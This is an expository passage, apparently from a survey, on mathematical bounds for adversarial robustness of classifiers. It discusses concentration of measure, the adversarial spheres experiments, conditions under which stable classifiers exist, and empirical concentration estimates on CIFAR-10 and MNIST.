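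In this result, the generator could have produced the altered image too, which answers the objection that the chain argument's path could run through blends nobody would ever submit. The theorem also extends to pairs of classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images and neither gives the same verdict to more than 49% of all images, then at least 81% of images have a single change of length $2L$ that reverses both verdicts. A second model may therefore offer little protection against a change aimed at the first.

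Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with trained networks, using generators with $d = 100$. For images resembling CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that any classifier will change its verdict on a quarter of images after alterations no larger than 10% of the images' typical length. The corresponding distances were 0.5% and 0.6% for two ordinary networks and 0.8% for one trained to resist attacks. When the altered image no longer had to come from the generator, these fell to about 0.02% for the ordinary networks and 0.2% for the resistant one. On pictures of house numbers, the limit was 36% and the networks' distances were about 3%, or 1.4% and below without the generator. The networks were therefore at least ten times more fragile than the theorem requires, so geometry of this kind can't explain most of their fragility.

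The shape of the boundary may explain some of the gap. A flat boundary achieves the theorem's limit when distance is measured in the generator's random numbers. Fawzi and colleagues compare it with a checkerboard, where the verdict alternates from square to square. With $d = 100$, about 4% of inputs are within 0.05 of a different verdict when the boundary is flat and runs through the middle, compared with more than 99% for a checkerboard.

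The theorem applies to any classifier, including human vision. If small changes can't fool people, then no smooth generator with a very large $d$ can describe natural images. Fawzi and colleagues leave open whether small changes can fool people or natural images have no such generator.

### Why large noise can miss a small danger

Nearly every input can be this close to a boundary even though image classifiers tolerate a lot of random noise, because in $n$ dimensions only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a random change's length points toward the boundary. Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near any equator for the same reason.

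Sutton and colleagues built a model in which a classifier is highly accurate and tolerates random noise, yet small, well-chosen changes can flip its decisions. Two equally common classes each fill a ball of radius 1, the centres of the balls are 0.1 apart, and the classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between them. In 150,528 dimensions, the overlap contains almost none of the balls' volume, even though they would appear to overlap almost completely in a drawing. The classifier's error rate is therefore below $10^{-80}$. For more than 99.9% of inputs, a well-chosen change of length 0.06 can still flip the decision. Random changes of length up to 2.5, about forty times as long, flip it for at most two inputs in ten million.

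They found a similar pattern in two networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ResNet50, a search found a change that worked on 94% of images. When they repeated their CIFAR-10 noise test at up to ten times that length, only 2.5% of those images flipped. For VGG19, the figures were 97% and 1.4%. The small CIFAR-10 networks had failed the noise test on 41% of images. The theory predicts a difference in this direction for larger images, but the networks and the number of classes also differ.

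If noise causes at least a few errors, a tester can still use the error rate to bound how far most noisy images are from an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* does this by applying the isoperimetric inequality to the noise itself. Suppose a tester adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each value of an image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Then at least half of the copies lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, although the noise itself has a length of about $55\sigma$ in 3,072 dimensions. Even if only one copy in a million is misclassified, at least half lie within $4.75\sigma$ of an error. The argument needs no assumption about how photographs are distributed, because the tester chose the distribution of the noise.

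Noise detects a nearby boundary better in two situations. If inputs lie extremely close to the boundary, even the small part of the noise that points toward it can carry them across. And if the noise has a fixed size per pixel, its total length grows with $\sqrt{n}$, which offsets the factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A tester who reports that a model withstood noise should therefore give the noise's total length as well as its size per pixel.

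### What binds a perfect classifier

The main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues doesn't apply to a classifier that never errs, because there are no mistakes for other inputs to be near. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) sorts earlier results by whether they require the classifier to make errors. Dohmatob lists his own *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues' theorem among those that do. He seems to be wrong about Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, since none of the four steps in its proof uses an error.

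Dohmatob's newer bound doesn't need one either. Suppose we pair each member of one class with a member of another, equally common class, so that as many pairs as possible are within $\epsilon$ of each other. Under attack, any classifier must fail on at least one member of each close pair. If it gives both the same verdict, one verdict is wrong, and if it gets both right, an attacker can replace either input with the other. So if 80% of members can be paired within $\epsilon$, no classifier can have an error rate under attack below 40%.

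His explicit formula for classes with few extreme members is less useful for small changes. It applies only when $\epsilon$ is at least the distance between the centres of the two classes. A change of that size is enough to turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other.

| Result | Assumptions about inputs | Assumptions about the classifier | What counts as a failure | Binds a perfect classifier? |
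|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, sphere and cube | Each class has a density whose peak is not extremely high | The class's label covers at most half the space | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, main theorem | Measure concentrates | Error rate above $\alpha(b_1)$ | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, appendix | Measure concentrates | No verdict covers nearly all inputs | Prediction change | Yes |
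| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth generator makes them from normally distributed numbers | No verdict covers more than half the images (for the formula above) | Prediction change | Yes |
| Dohmatob, explicit formula | Two equally common classes with few extreme members; $\epsilon$ at least the distance between their centres | None | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Sutton and colleagues, two balls | Two equally common classes, each in a ball, with limited peak density | Flat boundary halfway between the balls | Corrupted instance | Not a limit on all classifiers |

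Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe Shafahi and colleagues' theorem as being about prediction change. The two definitions agree for inputs the classifier gets right.

But a perfect classifier is also right about the altered input, so if its verdict changes, the correct verdict has changed too, as it did when the benefit claimant moved abroad. For such a classifier, these theorems show that members of different classes can lie very close together. No better model could remove that closeness, but the resulting changes of verdict aren't flips, because the two inputs belong to different classes. If people agree that two images both show a cat, a classifier that labels one of them a truck is wrong, and these theorems don't show that every classifier must make that mistake.

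## A worked case: telling two spheres apart

It is hard to tell how much of an image network's instability is an unavoidable result of geometry, because nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs and no existing classifier labels them all correctly. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids both problems by using an invented task. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn with equal probability from a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Points are distributed uniformly over each sphere, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point came from.

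A simple rule solves the task by answering "inner" if the point is at most 1.15 from the centre and "outer" otherwise. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, note that this rule makes no errors and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. No classifier can do better, because a point halfway between the spheres is 0.15 from both.

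### No errors in 20 million points

Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, without giving it this rule. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its inputs and outputs zero if the total is negative. The trained network classified 20 million new points, half from each sphere, without error.

To search for errors, the researchers next took a random point on the inner sphere and repeatedly moved it in the direction that most raised the network's score for "outer", putting it back on the inner sphere after each step. The correct answer was therefore always "inner", so any change in the network's verdict was a flip to the wrong answer.

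The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. So a typical point was much closer to an error than to any other point in the sample.

These errors were points on the sphere itself, as likely to occur as any others, whereas some researchers had suggested that adversarial examples lie outside the data, where no real input would occur. When the search was free to leave the sphere, it found errors even closer, at an average distance of 0.08, about half the distance the ideal rule tolerates.

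The network's boundary looks nearly ideal in a flat slice along two random directions. In a slice along two directions the search found, the network misclassifies every point of the outer sphere. This hardly affects its accuracy, because a random point is almost never near that slice, with only about 2/500 of its squared length in any given plane. In two dimensions, the same kind of network learned the task from 100 points with no visible errors. Gilmer and colleagues could train one without findable errors only up to about 60 dimensions.

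### The distance an error rate allows

Suppose a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong. By the isoperimetric inequality, these errors are farthest from the average point if they form a cap around one pole. A random point's height above the equator is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A cap covering a share $\mu$ of the sphere therefore begins at a height of about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $\mu$ higher up. Since the average height is zero, the average distance to an error is at most about

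$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof in the paper's appendix includes an extra factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't belong there, and the curve that Gilmer and colleagues compare with their networks leaves it out. For small error rates, the formula gives these distances:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance, 500 dimensions | Largest average distance, 150,528 dimensions |
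|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 | 0.024 |

Making ten thousand times fewer errors only doubles the average distance between a point and the nearest error, from 0.10 to 0.21. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem implies that nearly all points are close to an error, not just the average one. At an error rate of 1%, about 99% of points lie within 0.21 of an error.

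Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with three kinds of network, the largest with eight layers and more than 29 million parameters. They trained each kind on datasets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and estimated the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error at several stages of training. All three kinds stayed close to the limit. A few networks seemed to do slightly better than the limit allows, which can happen when the search misses the nearest error or the estimated error rate is inaccurate. On the generated images that Fawzi and colleagues studied, however, networks were at least ten times more fragile than the theorem required.

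The comparison covers only networks that made enough errors to count in 100,000 random points. The network that made no errors in 20 million points falls somewhat short of the limit. Half of those points were on the inner sphere, so we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the limit would be 0.22, and a lower rate would raise it. The measured distance was 0.18, so this network's errors were closer to typical points than its error rate required.

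Any remaining error therefore puts most points near a mistake, but how near depends on the error rate and the dimension. To keep 99% of inner points more than 0.15 from an error on their sphere, a classifier in 500 dimensions would need an error rate below about 7 in a billion, even if its errors were packed into a cap. At that rate, a tester would need about 150 million random points to expect one error, so an ordinary accuracy test couldn't distinguish this classifier from one with ten times the error rate.

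### A network with 500 readable coefficients

A ReLU network's boundary is too complicated to write down, so Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler "quadratic" network, whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the input, which makes no difference on a sphere, the network answers "outer" when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1.$$

Here the $z_i$ are the point's rotated coordinates and the $\alpha_i$ are coefficients set by training. The boundary is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along each axis.

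This network makes no errors exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. If some $\alpha_i$ is greater than 1, the inner point with all its length along axis $i$ scores above 1, and the network misclassifies it as "outer". If some $\alpha_i$ is less than $1/1.3^2$, the outer point along that axis scores below 1, and the network misclassifies it as "inner".

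With an unlimited supply of training points, every coefficient ended up in this range, so the network had no adversarial examples on either sphere. Gilmer and colleagues then trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of a million points. This time 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. They estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$, using a normal approximation that may be inaccurate for events this rare. (An earlier version of the paper reported 394 wrong coefficients and an error rate of about $10^{-11}$.)

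A network can be this accurate with so many wrong coefficients because a random point's squared length is spread over all 500 axes, so the sum is close to the average coefficient. Suppose half of the coefficients are 0.4 and half are 1.2. All 500 are wrong, but their average is 0.8, and the network would misjudge fewer than one random point in a trillion on either sphere. A typical inner point has half of its squared length on the axes with the high coefficients. If we move the point about 0.26 along the sphere to raise that share to three quarters, the sum reaches 1, and moving it any further in that direction reverses the verdict.

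Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from a perfect solution and continued training. Its initial probability of "outer" was 0.0016 for inner points and 0.9994 for outer ones, so it classified every point correctly, but moving these probabilities closer to 0 and 1 would still reduce the training loss. The average loss went down while the loss on the worst points rose sharply. After 1,000 steps, the search could find adversarial examples again. The network was no longer perfectly accurate, but a test on random points would not have revealed the errors.

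A network can appear perfect even when it is too small to classify every point correctly. In a network with 1,000 hidden units and 2,000-dimensional inputs, at least half of the coefficients must be zero, so it misclassifies any point on the outer sphere that lies along the corresponding axes. Its estimated error rates were still $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer one.

### Zero error was attainable

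The bound limits only classifiers that make errors, and training can produce one that makes none, as it did with the quadratic network. The network's failures came from too little data, too small a network or an objective that kept rewarding confidence, rather than from any property of the spheres.

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, found the same dependence on data with an even simpler model, which had one weight for each squared coordinate. With a large training set, their search found no errors. With 1,000 training points, the model classified all 100,000 test points correctly, but the search found a point that the model misclassified with more than 99% confidence. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, didn't help, because the true solution has large weights.

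Building a true fact about the task into the model did help. Bekasov and Murray built in the expectation that all the weights would be similar, as they must be if the boundary is a sphere, and averaged over many models that fitted the data. At the worst point their search could find, the wrong answer then got a probability of only 34%, so the verdict stayed correct. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, describe the extreme case, in which a model's answer can't change when the input is rotated and one training point from each sphere is enough.

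In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) use the distances between points instead. Two inner points are usually about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. Their method links any two points less than about 1.49 apart, so the inner points form one tightly linked group and the outer points have almost no links. Moving a new point by up to 0.0375 rarely changes this pattern. They proved that, with a modest amount of data, the share of points on which the resulting classifier fails shrinks exponentially with the dimension. This is consistent with the bound, since errors that rare can stay at a fixed distance as the dimension grows. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point fails on the outer sphere, because outer points are usually closer to inner points than to each other.

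Ordinary networks may instead learn too much about the particular points they were trained on. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes a later experiment in which the spheres had radii of 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and a network was trained on between 4,000 and 65,000 points. Moving a training point straight onto the other sphere changes its correct label. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) reports that a network trained on this kind of data misclassifies all of its training points after such a move, although it does well on new random points. The network's verdict stays the same when it should change, and a flip rate would not detect this failure.

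### From spheres to photographs

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The bound depends on the sphere looking the same in every direction. Photographs lack this symmetry, so a designer can't build it into a network, and a region of errors need not be close to most images.

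Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Most of the variation among these images lies in about 100 directions. The researchers took the direction with the most variation and marked off the region beyond a certain point along it, choosing the point so that the region contained 1% of the images. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3 for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, and 5.0 for a network trained to resist attacks, which had a 1.4% error rate. So no theorem can guarantee an average distance below 6.59 for every set containing 1% of the images, and the ordinary network's errors were about five times closer than that. But the marked region wasn't the error set of any real classifier, and a theorem about the errors that classifiers actually make might give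 a tighter limit.

Photographs in a class may also vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the images in a CIFAR-10 class have about 10 dimensions by one measure and 20 by another, out of a possible 3,072. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a classifier with a 1% error rate could have an average distance of about 0.5 from a point to the nearest error, five times as far as in 500 dimensions. This weakens the case that geometry forces errors to be close to real photographs. It is less reassuring about altered photographs, because an attacker can change all 3,072 values and leave the set of natural images.

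*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* tested its noise argument on five networks trained on photographs from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. As with the spheres, the distance from a typical noisy copy to the nearest error was close to the largest that the error rate allowed. But the noise spreads these copies over every dimension, so they meet the theorem's assumptions, which the original photographs may not.

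## When a stable classifier exists

How unstable a classifier has to be depends on how much room each class takes up. In the cube, according to Shafahi and colleagues, the share of a class that can be safe is at most its peak density $U_c$ times a factor that shrinks as the allowed change gets longer. A class that occupies a volume $v$ has a peak density of at least $1/v$, and volumes become minute in many dimensions. If a class uses a fraction $a$ of every pixel's range, its volume is $a^n$, so its peak density grows exponentially with the dimension $n$. The bound then gives no information about changes shorter than about

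$$\sqrt{\frac{n \ln(1/a)}{\pi}}.$$

The longest diagonal of the cube has length $\sqrt{n}$, so for $a = 0.5$ the bound only starts to apply at about 47% of the diagonal, however many pixels the image has.

But a stable classifier needs more than classes with small volumes. Small volumes can make the bound uninformative, which doesn't prove that the classes are safe. Suppose two classes each fill half of a smaller cube, in which every value lies between 0 and 0.5. In 3,072 dimensions their peak density is about $10^{925}$, far too high for the bound on the whole cube to be useful. The smaller cube is a half-size copy of the whole one, so the same theorem applies inside it with every distance halved, and at most 1.4% of inputs are safe from a change of length 0.5.

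### Localized and separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, gave one condition that a robust classifier requires and another that guarantees one exists. The required condition is that some class is localized, meaning that a region $S$ holds at least $1-\delta$ of the class's members but has a volume of at most $Ce^{-n\epsilon}$, for some constant $C$. They called such a class "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, so Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) switched to "localized" in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Their example of the difference is a class that fills a small cube evenly. Shrinking the cube makes the class more localized but does not affect concentration of measure when distance is the number of values changed.

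To see why a robust classifier requires localization, suppose a classifier fails on at most a fraction $\delta$ of inputs when an attacker can change each input by up to $\epsilon$.

1. The failure rate is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of $\delta$ or less. Let $A$ be the region where the classifier gives that class's label.
2. If a member of the class withstands every such change, then $A$ contains the member and everything within $\epsilon$ of it. So if we trim a layer of thickness $\epsilon$ from the edge of $A$, the remainder still holds at least $1-\delta$ of the class.
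3. In high dimensions, that layer contains nearly all of the volume. If $A$ fits inside a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a close relative of the isoperimetric inequality, implies that the remainder has at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$ of the volume of $A$.

For $n = 3{,}072$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, nearly the whole class has to fit into about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the volume of the region assigned its label.

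This theorem is weaker than it looks, because Pal and colleagues also assume that all data stays at least 0.1 away from the edge of the ball, so that no change can take an input outside it. That assumption alone confines the data to about $10^{-140}$ of the ball's volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. A sphere has no edge, so it needs no such assumption, and we can prove the result there by reversing the argument in Shafahi and colleagues' proof. If a class's label covers at most half of the sphere and 99% of the class's members withstand a change of 0.1, then that 99% lies in the safe region, which covers at most $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions.

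The 2024 paper also avoids the assumption, for an attacker who can change $k$ values of an image by any amount. If the class's label covers half of the cube, the region that holds nearly all of the class has a volume of at most $2e^{-k^2/n}$. In $n = 3{,}072$ dimensions, this bound exceeds 1 for $k$ up to 46, so it gives no information there, but at $k = 300$ it is about $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

Localization alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes can occupy the same small region. If both are spread evenly over it, no classifier can tell them apart, even on unchanged inputs. A robust classifier does exist if the classes are also separated. Specifically, each class $k$ must have a region $S_k$ that contains at least a share $1-\delta$ of its members, and at most a share $\gamma$ of its members may lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's region. Then some classifier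 fails on at most a share $\delta + \gamma$ of inputs under changes of up to $\epsilon$.

The proof constructs a stable classifier that gives label $k$ to every point within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ and farther than $\epsilon$ from every other class's region. It can label other points arbitrarily. If a point in $S_k$ is more than $2\epsilon$ from the other regions, changing it by at most $\epsilon$ leaves it within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$ and more than $\epsilon$ from the others, so it keeps its label. The classifier can fail only on members of class $k$ that are outside $S_k$, at most a share $\delta$, or within $2\epsilon$ of another region, at most a share $\gamma$.

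This argument doesn't use the volume of the regions, and neither does a simpler version that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) had already proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, moving an example by less than $r$ doesn't change the answer of a classifier that picks the nearest class. So separation is what makes a stable classifier possible. In high dimensions, small volume comes with separation, because two classes that are far apart can't both be large.

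Pal and colleagues suspect that a gap of $\epsilon$ might be enough instead of $2\epsilon$, but in general it isn't. For example, the two spheres studied by Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart, and no classifier for them can withstand changes larger than half that gap.

### A small cap on a large sphere

Pal and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes on a sphere of radius 1. The "cap" class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$, measured along the surface. Its members are equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1, so they crowd together near $P$, where the density has no upper limit. The "background" class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' bound gives no information about the cap class because its density is unlimited, and it doesn't apply to the background class because that label covers more than half of the sphere.

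Pal and colleagues' classifier puts its boundary at the rim of the cap. A change of length $\epsilon$ can move a fraction $\epsilon/0.1$ of the cap class across it, which is 10% for a change of 0.01 and half for a change of 0.05. Almost none of the background class can be moved across, because a narrow ring around a small cap contains a negligible part of a high-dimensional sphere. A change of 0.056 therefore leaves 44% of the cap class and practically all of the background class safe. When two classes each fill half of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same change leaves at most 1% of inputs safe.

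The rim is a poor place for the boundary, though. Suppose the classifier instead labels everything within 0.8 of $P$ as "cap". Every member of the cap class then keeps its label under a change of 0.6. Such a change can alter a background point's label only if the point lies within 1.4 of $P$, and in 3,072 dimensions fewer than one in $10^{20}$ do, because almost the whole surface is about 1.57 away. This classifier is stable on practically every input even though the classes touch at the rim. Yang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the example, since it requires a gap between every pair of members from different classes, but Pal and colleagues' condition allows rare exceptions.

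### Four ways around the bounds

Shafahi and colleagues listed ways to escape their theorems, including data with few dimensions. If photographs lie on a thin sheet inside the cube, the sheet has no volume, the peak density is infinite and the bound gives no information. They reply that an attacker could first add a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the sheet some thickness, and then attack the thickened data. This restores little of the bound. For a flat 20-dimensional sheet in a 3,072-dimensional cube, noise of up to 0.03 per value leaves the sheet so thin that the bound only starts to apply to changes of length about 52, almost the cube's longest diagonal.

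Another way to avoid unstable decisions is to let the classifier output "don't know". The regions with a definite label can then be small and far apart. An attacker could still push inputs into the "don't know" region, which would mean more referrals and longer waits at a benefits office.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that a "don't know" option at most doubles the size of the changes a classifier can withstand. Suppose a classifier with this option is right about an input $x$, and for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the same answer or declines. We can turn it into a classifier that always answers. When the original declines an input, the new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that input for one the original accepts, and uses that label. If an attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$,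 the search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range. Anything it finds is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label is right. The new classifier therefore withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$ without ever declining.

The search may take far too long for this to be a practical defence, but it is useful for checking other people's claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any researchers had built.

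Using fewer features can also help, provided the classifier stays accurate. Shafahi and colleagues mention compressing images or rounding their pixel values. A housing office could do something similar by reducing each application to rent, income and household size before deciding. An application's tone could then affect the decision only by changing how the office extracted those three numbers.

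The last option is to make adversarial examples hard to find, even if they exist. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) proves that this is possible for tasks designed for the purpose. Each input comes with a short digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker with unlimited computing power could alter the input and find a matching signature by trying every possibility, but a realistic attacker couldn't if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper leaves open whether anything similar works for images. The approach seems poorly suited to applications written in ordinary language, because claimants write the text themselves and may reword it by accident. Priest's 36 rewrites of each complaint turned up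 different verdicts without any clever search.

### Enlarging an image without adding anything

Shafahi and colleagues proved that raising the dimension of images need not make them easier to attack. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of $b \times b$ identical pixels. If every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of length $\epsilon$ on at least a share $p$ of a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length $b\epsilon$ on at least the same share, and the reverse also holds. The enlarged image is also $b$ times as long as the original, so the relative size of the change stays the same.

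The proof turns each kind of classifier into the other. We can use a classifier for enlarged digits on small ones by enlarging them first. This copies the change to each pixel $b^2$ times, so a change of length $\epsilon$ becomes one of length $b\epsilon$. An attack of length $\epsilon$ on the small image therefore succeeds only if the classifier for enlarged digits fails under a change of length $b\epsilon$. To use a classifier for small digits on enlarged ones, we can average each block back into one pixel, which shrinks a change of length $b\epsilon$ to at most $\epsilon$.

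Trained networks didn't automatically reach this limit. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered to fool it, doubling the image's width and height roughly doubled the change the network could withstand, as the theorem predicts. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost as many values as digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels, but they were far easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this is because the photographs vary in more complex ways and so have a lower peak density.

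Copying pixels is an unusual way to add dimensions, because the copies add no information, whereas a better camera records more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the setting too simple to be conclusive. But it is still a counterexample to the claim that more dimensions always make stable classification harder.

This is partly why Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". Every classification problem has a limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, so adversarial examples are always inevitable if large enough changes are allowed. The limit depends on the data, how we measure changes and what the attacker can do. Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so nobody can calculate the limit for them. Shafahi and colleagues still suspect that the limit for complex images is much worse than people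 would expect.

### Existence without a recipe

Pal and colleagues proved that a stable classifier exists for separated classes, but they gave no general way to find it. Their construction requires knowing the regions $S_k$, which for photographs would mean already knowing which of all possible images show a cat. A finite set of examples may not be enough to recover those regions, which is why copying the nearest training point's label failed on Gilmer and colleagues' well-separated spheres. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for any amount of training data, there are tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists but none can be learned from that much data.

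In special cases, the geometry leads to a usable method. In 2024, Pal and colleagues built a classifier that represents each class by a set of boxes, each with an allowed range for every pixel. It outputs the label of the box that the fewest pixels fall outside. If $d_1$ pixels fall outside that box and $d_2$ fall outside the nearest box with a different label, changing fewer than $(d_2 - d_1)/2$ pixels cannot change the output. On at least half of the MNIST test images, the classifier was right and provably stayed right after any change to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. They report that good boxes are harder to learn for more complicated images.

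### Separation when people disagree

All of this assumes that every input has one true label, an assumption that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state explicitly. If one informed official would grant an application and another would refuse it, the application belongs to both classes, so the distance between the classes is zero.

Image researchers can usually set such cases aside. In a training set of 73,257 photographs of house numbers, Yang and colleagues found one image that appeared twice with different labels and another that was very noisy. They left out these three examples when reporting the gap between classes. An office that decides benefit claims can't set contested applications aside, because they are among those it most needs to decide well.

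Pal and colleagues' theorems allow one input to have different labels with different probabilities. If 60% of officials would grant an application and 40% would refuse it, any fixed verdict counts as wrong at least 40% of the time, even if nobody alters the application. Contested cases like this add to the failure rate that the theorems permit, so the guarantee is weak for a task with many of them.

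The theorem is more useful for clear cases. Suppose all officials find hardship when a claimant has less than £100 a week left after rent, none find it when the claimant has more than £500, and they disagree about amounts in between. A cut-off at £300 is at least £200 away from every clear case, so small errors in the figures can't reverse a clear verdict. They can still reverse the verdict for a claimant with £299 left.

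Separation also depends on how we measure distance. If we count edited letters, "not in work" and "now in work" are one edit apart, so even clear cases with opposite verdicts have almost no gap between them. The 2024 version of the theorem holds for any measure of distance, so we could choose one that ignores wording and counts only differences in the relevant facts. Clear cases with opposite verdicts might then be far apart, and a stable classifier would exist for them. But someone would first have to decide which facts are relevant and how much each counts, and in a contested case that may be what people disagree about.

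## What measurements on real images show

Nobody knows exactly how photographs are distributed among all possible images, but researchers can estimate from samples how strongly they concentrate. If they concentrated strongly enough, any classifier that made even a few mistakes would misclassify something close to nearly every photograph. In the standard collections of small images, the concentration is far too weak to make this unavoidable.

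### The error region that grows least

Suppose a classifier misjudges 5% of photographs. How many more an attacker can reach depends on where those errors lie. If they are scattered among the other photographs, nearly every photograph may have an error close by, but if they all lie in a remote corner, few will. To find out what concentration forces on every classifier, we need the error region that grows least when we widen it by the size of the attack:

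$$h(\alpha, \epsilon) = \min_{E}\,\{\,\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E) \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

Here $\mu(E)$ is the share of photographs in region $E$, and $E_\epsilon$ is that region plus everything within $\epsilon$ of it. A classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ must fail under attack on at least a share $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$ of photographs.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this minimum from samples. Nobody can try every region, so they searched only among simple shapes. They proved that the minimum over these shapes approaches the true minimum if the number of shapes and the number of samples grow together in the right way. For an attacker who can change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, the search has four steps.

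1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, and keep those in the most crowded areas.
2. Sort these images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error region, and adjust the number of images kept in step 1 until the region holds about a share $\alpha$ of all images.
4. Widen the region by $\epsilon$ and count the images it now contains, using images that played no part in the search.

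This keeps the errors away from crowded areas, because a region that touches a dense cluster soon swallows it.

On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 8/255 (about 0.03), a region that held 5.94% of the test images grew to hold 18.13%. Concentration alone would therefore allow a classifier with a 5.94% error rate to fail on only 18.13% of images under attack. A leading attack-resistant network of the time, published by Madry and colleagues in 2018, failed on 52.96%. That network also misclassified 12.70% of images without any attack, so a fairer comparison starts from a larger region. One that held 14.22% of the images grew to hold 29.21%, still little more than half of the network's failure rate under attack.

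The match was much closer on MNIST's handwritten digits. With a cap of 0.3, the network failed on 10.70% of images, and the best region grew from 1.35% to 8.28%. The network seemed to be almost as robust as its error rate allowed.

A better search overturned that conclusion. Any region a search finds gives only an upper limit on the true minimum, so apart from sampling error, a better search can only lower the estimate. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, which have a single flat boundary. The distance from an image to a half-space has a simple formula, and the search has far fewer numbers to adjust. They tested both methods on normally distributed data in 784 dimensions, where the true minimum is known from theory. A region that holds half of the data must hold at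 least 84.13% of it after being widened by one standard deviation. The half-space search gave 84.18%, while the box search found only regions that grew to 100%.

On images, the half-space estimates were lower in every setting:

| Images | Cap on the change to each value | Size of error region sought | After widening, boxes | After widening, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
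| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |
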